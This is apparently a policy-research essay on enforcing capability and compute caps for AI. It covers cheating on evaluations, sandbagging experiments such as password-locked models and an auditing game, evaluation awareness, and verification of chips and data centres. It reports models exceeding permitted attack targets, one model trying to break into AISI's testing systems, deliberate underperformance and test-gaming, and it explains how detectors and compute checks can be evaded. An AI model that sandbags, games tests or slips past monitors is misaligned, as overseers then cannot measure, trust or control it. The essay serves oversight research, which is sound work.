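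Developers can probably reduce the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI built the test after a particular incident, so a perfect result may not carry over to other kinds of cheating. Mowshowitz still warns users about the later GPT-6.2 Astra exploiting flaws in how people score its work.

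A system's score depends on how testers count the runs in which it cheated, and the right way to count them isn't obvious. Suppose it succeeds honestly in 50 runs out of 100, cheats in 30 and fails in 20. It scores 50% if testers count cheating as failure, 71% if they throw those runs out, and 80% if they overlook the cheating. Counting cheating as failure is sensible when a company wants credit for a high score. When testers are checking a cap, this method can understate what the system can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. It is better to close the shortcut and run the task again.

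Cheating can also be evidence of a capability other than the one being tested. In one AISI test, a mistake in the setup had made the task impossible. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed, and even success would have revealed nothing about the model's ability to do the intended task, but inspectors enforcing a limit on hacking would want to know about it.

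### Getting the most out of a model

Testers can close much of the gap that comes from known methods. They should start with the settings the developer uses in its own products, then try several levels of reasoning, third-party scaffolds, many attempts and some further training. They also need to test these in combination, because the effect of one often depends on another. For GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 percentage points on the standard setup but only about three on the adapted one.

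Reading the records of failed attempts is at least as useful as running more of them. OpenAI became suspicious because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, could hardly play simple games. Its researchers read the attempts and saw that the model was working out each game afresh after every move, because the official software kept deleting its reasoning. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The researchers could find the cause because they knew how the model was trained and could read its reasoning. Outside testers often lack this information. AISI, for example, didn't have full access to the reasoning of two of the OpenAI models in its cheating study.

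A cap would also change the developer's incentives. OpenAI looked for better settings because a score of 7.8% was embarrassing. Under a ceiling, a low score would keep the model legal, so the company would have a strong reason to leave the settings alone. Regulators would need people who gain from high scores, such as outside teams paid a bounty for getting a permitted system over the limit. The ARC Prize competitions suggest that this needn't cost much. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams took part in 2026 and that the organisers awarded nearly $1 million in prizes, with another $700,000 left unclaimed. The best private score on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The rise shows how much many motivated outsiders can find, but it doesn't measure the elicitation gap of any one model, because the teams could build and train their own systems.

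Testers should also record how the best score rises as they put in more work. If another month of effort by a skilled team adds nothing, there is some reason to think that the remaining gap is small. AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems, but still acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate the most that models can do. All the methods above depend on the model trying to do well, so deliberate underperformance would undermine them. METR has improved its automated monitors for catching both this and cheating.

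### Choosing a safety margin

Since some gap will remain, a developer should stop below the ceiling by a margin that allows for better methods. Companies have set this margin largely by judgment. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from better tools and further training. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and also every three months.

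Krajewski and colleagues' formula, again with *α* at 0.3, gives the point where a developer would have to stop if the ceiling were 80%.

| Future methods are worth | Highest score at which to stop |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times the training compute | 76% |
| 5 times | 70% |
| 20 times | 58% |
| 1,000 times | 17% |

Based on the 2023 survey, a fivefold allowance would have been reasonable. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard setup would then have put it almost exactly at the permitted level, even though it could score 100%. A regulator could instead base the margin on the largest improvement seen so far, GPT-5.6 Sol's rise of 82 points. But that is more than the whole distance from zero to the ceiling, so no system would be legal.

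The margin also has to grow with the length of the cap. If better methods double a model's effective training compute every year, they multiply it by about 1,000 over ten years, and the developer has to stop at 17%. If regulators tested again every year, the margin would need to cover only one year's improvement, and the developer could stop at 76%. But this works only if regulators can withdraw a system found to be over the limit. Once a company has published the weights, people can keep running their copies whatever the next test shows, so the first margin has to cover the whole period.

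Regulators can measure in advance one part of the gap between a system's test score today and what it could do later. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so after five years a given budget will buy about 1,000 times as much inference. Testers could use that much inference now by spending 1,000 times as much. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard setup cost $26,000, so the larger test would cost $26 million, which two governments could easily afford.

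Testing cannot cover new methods, such as scaffolds that nobody has thought of yet. Engineers who design a bridge to carry several times its expected load have records of how heavy traffic gets and how often steel fails. AI developers have only a few years of records, in which gains from better use of a model range from almost nothing to over 80 points. The best argument for a moderate margin is that these gains may be shrinking as developers build good memory and tool use into their products. AISI's results on scaffolds are consistent with this explanation, but also with the two others that AISI gives.

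A margin can therefore be justified for known kinds of methods, a stated budget and a short period, but for a cap lasting a decade it would be closer to a guess. The past record may also be a poor guide because people did most of the work behind it. Under a plan such as Plan A, a huge number of expert-level AI systems could look for better ways of using the permitted models, unless the rules forbade it.

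## Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Someone can instruct a model to fail, for example through a prompt that the testers don't see, or train it to fail unless it sees a secret signal. A model can also hold back without being asked to, because a low score serves a goal that it acquired in training or found in its instructions. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure, where the model lacks the ability, and from refusal, where it openly declines.

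### Why a ceiling rewards low scores

A company under a ceiling would have an incentive not to test a model at its best settings, and the same incentive could lead it to make the model underperform on purpose. If the limit is 80 and a model that cost a billion dollars can score 90, the company can sell it only if inspectors measure 80 or less. This motive requires only that companies want to make money, so it exists even if AI systems never have goals of their own. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Governments could have a similar motive if they wanted a stronger model than their rivals knew about.

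A model's own motive for underperforming requires more assumptions. The model would need a goal that reaches beyond the test, and it would have to predict that a high score could lead people to retrain or shelve it. The goal need not be malicious. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt gives a model the goal of helping as many users as possible. The prompt adds that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would get the model modified so that it could no longer help anyone, and it instructs the model to underperform covertly. A note before each question presents it as part of such a test and states that builds "above the ceiling" will have the capability removed. The questions themselves are harmless. Because the prompt tells the model what to do, the experiment doesn't show whether a model would reason this way unprompted, but the reasoning is easy to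 follow and most of its premises would be true under a real cap.

Sandbagging could also arise by accident. As Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a developer who tries to remove a dangerous skill with shallow unlearning may only teach the model not to display it. Under a cap, developers would have many more reasons to remove skills, so some might wrongly believe they had complied.

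### Models that someone told to fail

Models are already good at underperforming on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a broad exam, then asked the models to aim for particular lower scores. The models that were best at reasoning and following instructions were also the most susceptible to these requests. A model that can score 60% on demand is much harder for testers to catch than one that gets everything wrong.

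People who deliberately answer wrongly can score worse than chance, and neuropsychologists use this to catch those who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tests, so a person who scores 10 almost certainly knew many of the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models, and the test missed their underperformance. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Meta's Llama-3-8B, chose E or F for 58% of its answers. Testers could look for such patterns whatever the score, although a more capable model would presumably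 spread its answers more naturally.

Inspectors can prevent most instructed sandbagging by supplying everything the model reads, so that nobody else can insert an instruction to fail. Sandbagging that comes from training is harder to rule out, because training changes the model's weights.

### Password-locked models

To study trained sandbagging, researchers need models known to have a hidden ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and several colleagues introduced "password-locked" models, which they trained to answer properly when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a weaker model when it didn't. Anyone with the password could then measure the hidden ability. They found that a little further training on good answers reliably brought the ability back without the password.

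That result was encouraging, but the researchers knew which models they had locked, and an inspector would not. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, published a more realistic exercise in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging.

Two of the five models underperformed on purpose. Cedar underperformed on almost everything, imitating a much smaller model, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three did not underperform on purpose, but the first team had given two of them odd habits that might look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small public model, with layers that did nothing added to make it look bigger.

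The testers first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the honest models, and decided that Cedar was the only model they would be confident in deploying. They suspected even Yew, although they could compare it with an unpadded copy of the same model that they knew was honest. They expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, and read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate.

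In a second phase, the testers had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They trained repeatedly on one correct solution that a stronger model had written for a task. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the testers raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared Maple. But they ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking exercises, and wrongly stopped suspecting Oak. In the end they judged two of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would get two and a half right on average.

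When the researchers later trained Oak on one correct solution, its score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 points when they gave it the password. The training would therefore have revealed that Oak was underperforming on purpose, but it would also have exaggerated by how much. Training sometimes improved models that were not underperforming on purpose, too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and that gain had kept it under suspicion during the game.

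The exercise covered ten methods, some tried only afterwards. The most useful one that needed no training was the deception probe, a simple classifier that testers fit to a model's internal activity while it makes honest and dishonest statements, then apply while it answers the test. The probes correctly identified Cedar in the first phase, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Training the models on unrelated tasks worked against Cedar but not against a narrow sandbagger such as Oak, and training them not to refuse requests recovered nothing.

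The first team was trying to fool the testers, which made the game harder than catching a model that sandbags by accident. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the testers caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. But one rule made the game easier for the testers. It forbade the first team from training its models against detectors that read internal activity, and a dishonest developer could do such training. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate how often any method would succeed, because the two games included only ten models and one team of testers.

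### Recovering hidden ability from inside the model

Training changes the weights and requires correct answers. Two methods from 2026 avoid both by intervening in the model while it runs.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compare a model's internal state when it answers honestly with its state when it sandbags. At each layer, the state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The average difference between the honest and sandbagging states gives a direction, *v*, scaled to length one. The researchers then replace the model's position along that direction with its honest value, *t*:

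*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

The second term removes the model's existing value in that direction, and the third adds the honest value. In one small model, the typical value was −28 when locked and +68 when honest. The hidden ability appeared quite suddenly once the researchers had moved the value about 60% of the way, to roughly +30. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the missing performance. Le and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts, which only nudged the internal state, failed.

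Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the difference between locked and honest performance. It also worked on a model the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to fail whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. That model scored 85% normally and 4% with such a cue. Because 4% is far below the score expected from guessing, the neuropsychologists' test would also have detected the underperformance. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, so inspectors might be able to find such a direction without using dangerous questions.

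However, the direction depends on how the sandbagging came about. A direction found in a model instructed to fail didn't work on a model trained to fail. The method also didn't work on models with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of certain topics.

Niyigaba and colleagues looked instead at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. In four open models of 20 to 70 billion weights, groups of heads that normally worked together became less connected when the model was prompted to fail. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered part of the suppressed ability, always more than switching off the same number of random heads. It lowered honest performance by at most 1.25 percentage points. The size of the gain varied by model.

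Both methods compare the model's behaviour with an honest version of it, which researchers can easily get when they wrote the password or the prompt themselves. An inspector with an unknown model would have to find a condition under which it answers honestly, and could then run the test under that condition without using either method. The methods are still useful if inspectors can get honest answers to a few harmless questions and apply the result to dangerous ones. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of examples.

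| Method | What testers need | What it achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading answers, changing prompts | The ability to run the model with their own prompts | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Deception probes | The model's internal activity | Pointed to Cedar, with false alarms elsewhere |
| Training on one correct solution | The weights, or permission to train, and a solution from the same test | Restored Cedar and Oak, and raised some honest models |
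| Reference-grafting | Internal activity and examples of honest behaviour | Recovered 94–101% in eleven locked models, but failed with circuit breaking |
| Switching off attention heads | Control of the model's internals and examples of honest behaviour | Recovered part of the ability in four models |

### Models that choose to underperform

In the examples so far, people caused the models to underperform. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues, at the research organisation Apollo Research, in which models came closer to choosing this themselves. The models came across documentation saying that people would remove some of the models' abilities if they scored high in arithmetic. Nobody told the models to do badly, but some gave wrong answers to problems they could solve. The researchers had still designed the situation to tempt them to underperform.

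*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) searched for prompts that would make models more aware of being evaluated, and found that the models then underperformed more. On programming tasks, though, models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform on purpose and then produced correct code. The paper suggests that code is hard to get subtly wrong because it has to run. This is slightly reassuring for caps based on programming tests, at least for these models.

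Evidence from ordinary testing is thinner. METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. METR saw signs that GPT-5 sometimes knew it was being tested, but no strong sign that it was holding back. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, a behavior closely related to sandbagging. It found no confirmed case. Two Claude models often refused to take part, but testers can see and record a refusal.

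These checks relied partly on models writing out their reasoning. Taylor, the auditing game's lead author, wrote in 2026, as a personal view, that people can usually catch today's models when they deliberately misbehave, but that today's conditions may be unusually easy. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

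### Evaluation awareness

To sandbag only on tests, a model has to tell tests from real use. Models have become much more likely to recognise that they are probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an April 2026 summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests. Researchers inferred this from the model's internal activity, since it often didn't mention the thought. In June, Anthropic reported that a new model, Mythos 5, also had significant evaluation awareness that it didn't always put into words. Chinese models started later, but *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that they had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

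By November, Anthropic was using a stricter measure, which counts only cases where awareness of a test seems to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the results as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In the tests behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The 29%, 43% and 96% come from different tests and definitions, so they don't show a single rising trend. Still, anyone planning to test future models should assume that the models will usually suspect they are being tested.

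To fail a test on purpose, a model that suspects it is being tested also needs a reason to score low and enough control to make the low score believable. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI in situations where an agent meets a warning or a restriction and has to decide what to do. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The models also did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, apparently because they often guessed the purpose wrongly.

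A quick experiment on Claude models fits this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line named what the benchmark measured, which is the part that matters according to Hsu and Arnesen. peralice calls the result very tentative. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a related Anthropic finding that suppressing one internal signal of test awareness in a Claude model moderately increased its misbehaviour.

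Most of this work measures how models behave, whereas a cap concerns what they can do. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test may still solve every problem it is given. But the purpose of a cap's tests would be unusually easy to guess, because governments would probably publish the limits and the kinds of task they cover, and later models would learn about them from their training data.

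Testers can try to make tests look more like ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), OpenAI researchers take real conversations, with identifying details removed, and have a new model continue them. This should work well for testing everyday behaviour, but it is less suited to testing a capability ceiling, because very few people ask a chatbot for work at the limit of what the best experts can do, and such a request may look like a test wherever it appears.

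### How far further training can settle the question

Further training has the best record against sandbagging. It worked on password-locked models in 2024 and on both sandbaggers in the auditing game, where one demonstration was enough. A plausible reason is that a sandbagging model already has the skill, so training only has to change when the model uses it. That should take much less training than teaching the skill from scratch.

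Training is also more useful for enforcing a cap than the testers' final score in the game suggests. The testers had to say which models were underperforming on purpose, and honest models that improved after training confused them. Inspectors enforcing a cap don't need to know why a score was low. If one demonstration raises a model from 70% to 85% on new problems, a cap of 80% should rule it out whether or not it was sandbagging. But inspectors need to make sure the problems are new. In the game, several models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

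A more serious objection is that the locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. Researchers locked nearly all of them in similar ways, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags because of its own goals might adapt to resist unlocking. The sample is also small. A method that fails on a quarter of all models would still succeed on eleven in a row about 4% of the time, and eleven similarly locked models are weaker evidence than eleven independent cases.

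Training a narrow sandbagger on other tasks didn't restore its performance, so testers need correct solutions to the particular kind of task on which the model underperforms. In the game, a stronger model wrote them. No stronger model exists to write them for the most capable model in the world, and near a ceiling above expert level, no human could write them either. Where a computer can check the answers, testers could let the model make many attempts and reinforce the successful ones. But this won't work if the model deliberately fails every time, because there will be no successful attempts to reinforce.

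A dishonest developer is harder still to deal with, because it can find out in advance how inspectors will train its model and prepare the model for that training. It can also hand over a weaker model and keep the real one. No test of the supplied weights would reveal this, so inspectors would also have to examine the developer's computers and records.

If further training raises the model's score above the limit on new problems, the inspectors know it can exceed the limit. If the score stays below the limit, the result is less conclusive, but the inspectors can test how well their method finds hidden abilities. They could lock some of the abilities of a copy of the model behind a password and give the copy to a second team that doesn't know what they locked. If that team can't recover the abilities, the original's low score means very little. If it can, the low score is good evidence that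 the original's abilities aren't locked in any of the ways the inspectors know how to use.

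## Limits on computing power, and how they could be checked

Many proposals limit computing power, or compute, instead of capability, because a model can hide an ability from testers but can't change how much compute was used to train it. Developers decide how much compute to use before training begins, so a government can refuse permission before the model exists. A large training run also needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

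Few companies can make those chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

A limit on compute, however, caps capability only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability, and that amount produces more every year.

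### Counting the arithmetic

People usually estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, the model uses every weight in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, which brings the total to about six.

A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip this field uses as a unit, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, which all the times below also assume, 10,000 H100s would finish the training run in 17 days and 1,000 would take nearly six months.

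The rule needs adjusting for models that use only some of their weights for each token, since only those weights add to the computation. It also leaves out most of the computation in reinforcement learning, which goes into generating attempts at tasks.

### What the limits would trigger

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already sets a compute threshold. Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* and a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go further and ban some training.

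| Rule | Limit on training (FLOP) | Limit on chips or running speed | What happens above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Extra duties for the developer |
| Draft treaty, lower limit | 10²² | 16 H100s | Approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, upper limit | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | None | Ban |
| Aguirre, lower limit | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Licence |
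| Aguirre, upper limit | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Ban |

Developers may exceed the EU's computing threshold, but the AI Act then presumes that their general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It can also argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

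The treaty would ban even some new models trained with less compute than models anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

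Aguirre's ban starts at a thousand times as much compute. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare start theirs at 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. Such wide disagreement suggests that compute, though easy to count, is hard to translate into a level of ability.

Aguirre's limit on running speed is unusual, and it is relevant to the earlier example of a million fast copies of an expert. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At the limit of 10²⁰ operations a second, chips could in theory produce 500 million tokens a second. In practice they might manage a tenth of that, enough for a million copies each writing 50 tokens a second, over ten times faster than people talk. The limit would therefore allow roughly a million such copies if it covers all copies together, but would hardly restrict anything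 if it covers each copy separately.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer using a fixed limit *L* can achieve what would have taken *L* × *g*^*t* at the start. This adjusted quantity is called effective compute. If *g* is 3, the same limit permits 3⁴ = 81 times as much effective compute after four years.

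Threefold is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. But their data ended in 2023, and progress may well be faster now. METR thinks Anthropic's overall progress has sped up about twofold. If algorithmic progress has sped up as much, the halving time is now about four months.

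| Compute needed halves every | Improvement per year | Effective compute under a fixed limit after four years | Time until a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP fits under 10²⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 11 times as much | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 64 times | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 780 times | 2.8 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 4,100 times | 2.2 years |

A low limit might loosen more slowly than this. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, and a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that about 90% of improvements are of this kind. Progress might also slow if researchers had less compute for experiments. Another participant in that discussion thought restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That only makes sense if progress slows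 a great deal, because threefold improvement every year for 15 years would multiply effective compute by about 14 million.

Governments could compensate by lowering the limit every year. After four years of threefold annual improvement, the treaty's ban would have to start at about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP instead of 10²⁴ to permit the same ability. A hundred H100s could do that much training in under four days. Sixteen H100s, which the treaty lets people keep without monitoring, could do it in about three weeks, compared with five years for the original limit. To keep that time at five years, governments would have to cut the unmonitored allowance to a fifth of an H100, roughly the power of a good gaming card.

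This is why Scher and colleagues pair their compute limits with restrictions on research. Plan A instead leans toward letting compute grow while holding algorithms back. The reason, according to one of the replies under *Additional Research for Plan A* (2026), is that a secret project can copy a published algorithm but not chips.

### Ability that the training total misses

A limit on training also doesn't count the compute used to run the model. The draft treaty would let a customer use a thousand times as much inference compute on a hard problem as the developer used in testing, provided the chips were in a monitored facility.

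Further training uses a small part of the total computation but can have a large effect. In the 2023 survey described earlier, methods that involved further training typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original run. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, 1% is 4 × 10²² FLOP. The treaty's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would therefore still allow most of these methods.

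Distillation is another gap. A developer has a large "teacher" model write text and trains a smaller "student" on it, which can give the student much of the teacher's skill for far less compute. Training a student with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, well below the level the treaty bans. If the teacher has a trillion weights, generating those tokens takes another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a rule that counted this work would put the project over the limit. Under the EU's Act, the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, but it would still leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

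A model distilled from another seldom surpasses it, so distillation threatens control over who can reach the ceiling more than it threatens the ceiling itself. A small group that could never have trained an expert-level system might copy a good part of its capability by asking it enough questions and training a model on the answers.

### Locating the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking a compute limit into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declared compute is used as its owners say. The second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones.

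Inspectors would start at the factories, recording each new AI chip as it leaves the production line and following it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. The governments would shut down any factory that refused to allow this. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for some years, because a secret factory for leading chips would be too large and complex to build.

Existing chips are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for. The Plan A team expects to trace 98.5%, because governments that had made a deal could demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC.

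Experience with American export controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute and very roughly 3% of the world's. But nobody was inspecting Chinese data centres at the time. Under a treaty, inspectors would probably find smuggled chips in an ordinary commercial data centre quickly, and the main worry would be chips that a government was helping to hide.

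Inspectors can also know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced rules against renting chips this way to train advanced models (Wright, 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*).

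After tracing the chips, governments would have the chips' owners declare them and move them to data centres open to inspection. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of AI compute already sits in large data centres that owners could declare. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They might also be able to locate future chips by having them answer signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer shows how far the chip is from the server. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

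### Confirming that a data centre only runs models

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, so inspectors have to find out which the chips are doing. One approach is compute accounting, in which the operator records every job and inspectors check that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned training run.

How complete the inspectors' records must be depends on the limit. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 700,000 hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has nearly 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out a run of that size. The same data centre would have to train full-time for about eight years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so much rougher records would be enough to enforce it.

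Inspectors can check the records by repeating randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to arrange. Measuring the chips' power use is less intrusive, but a determined government could probably disguise training as ordinary use.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. Inspectors might divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside that would still be fast enough to send text to users. Training across groups requires the chips to exchange updates to the model's weights, and each update is about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. If 128 chips can write 50,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, a link just fast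 enough for that text would take nearly twelve days to send one full update, and a training run needs thousands of updates.

The method requires only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never have to see the company's code. But developers can weaken it by compressing the updates and exchanging them less often. A group of 128 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months. And in reinforcement learning, the restricted groups could generate the attempts and send them out as ordinary text for other chips to learn from.

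Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of check, so that a cheat would have to get past all of them. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start on these soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the technical tools, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until there is much more research.

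*Introducing Plan A* estimates that getting the monitoring technology ready would take one to two years. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, thinks that a pause on training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Switching them off is a reliable check, but it defeats the purpose of a cap, which is to keep using the permitted systems. Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. That cost is small enough that the main obstacles are technical readiness and political will.

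### Searching for hidden sites

Inspectors also have to look for undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the hardest part of enforcement, because the signs that distinguish a data centre from other buildings disappear as it gets smaller. The table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need to reach the computing limits in two of the proposed bans.

| Size of hidden site | What someone could see from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
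| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers that are unusual for so small a building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9½ months |

One automated search of satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about the consumption of 10,000 H100s, and missed all four that used less. Electricity records are also better for finding large sites than small ones. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could visit them one by one. A site with 100 chips is harder to pick out because it uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there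 are millions of those businesses.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also stress that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

The table shows a difficult choice about where to set the limit. Aguirre's ban is practical to police because only an enormous hidden site could break it within a year, but better algorithms might let developers build something dangerous while staying under the limit. The institute's ban leaves a larger safety margin against better algorithms, but 100 chips in a container could break it in under ten months. If chip factories are under control, the search for secret sites gets easier with time, because no new chips would reach them and inspectors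 would be looking for a fixed and ageing stock.

### What the missing chips could do

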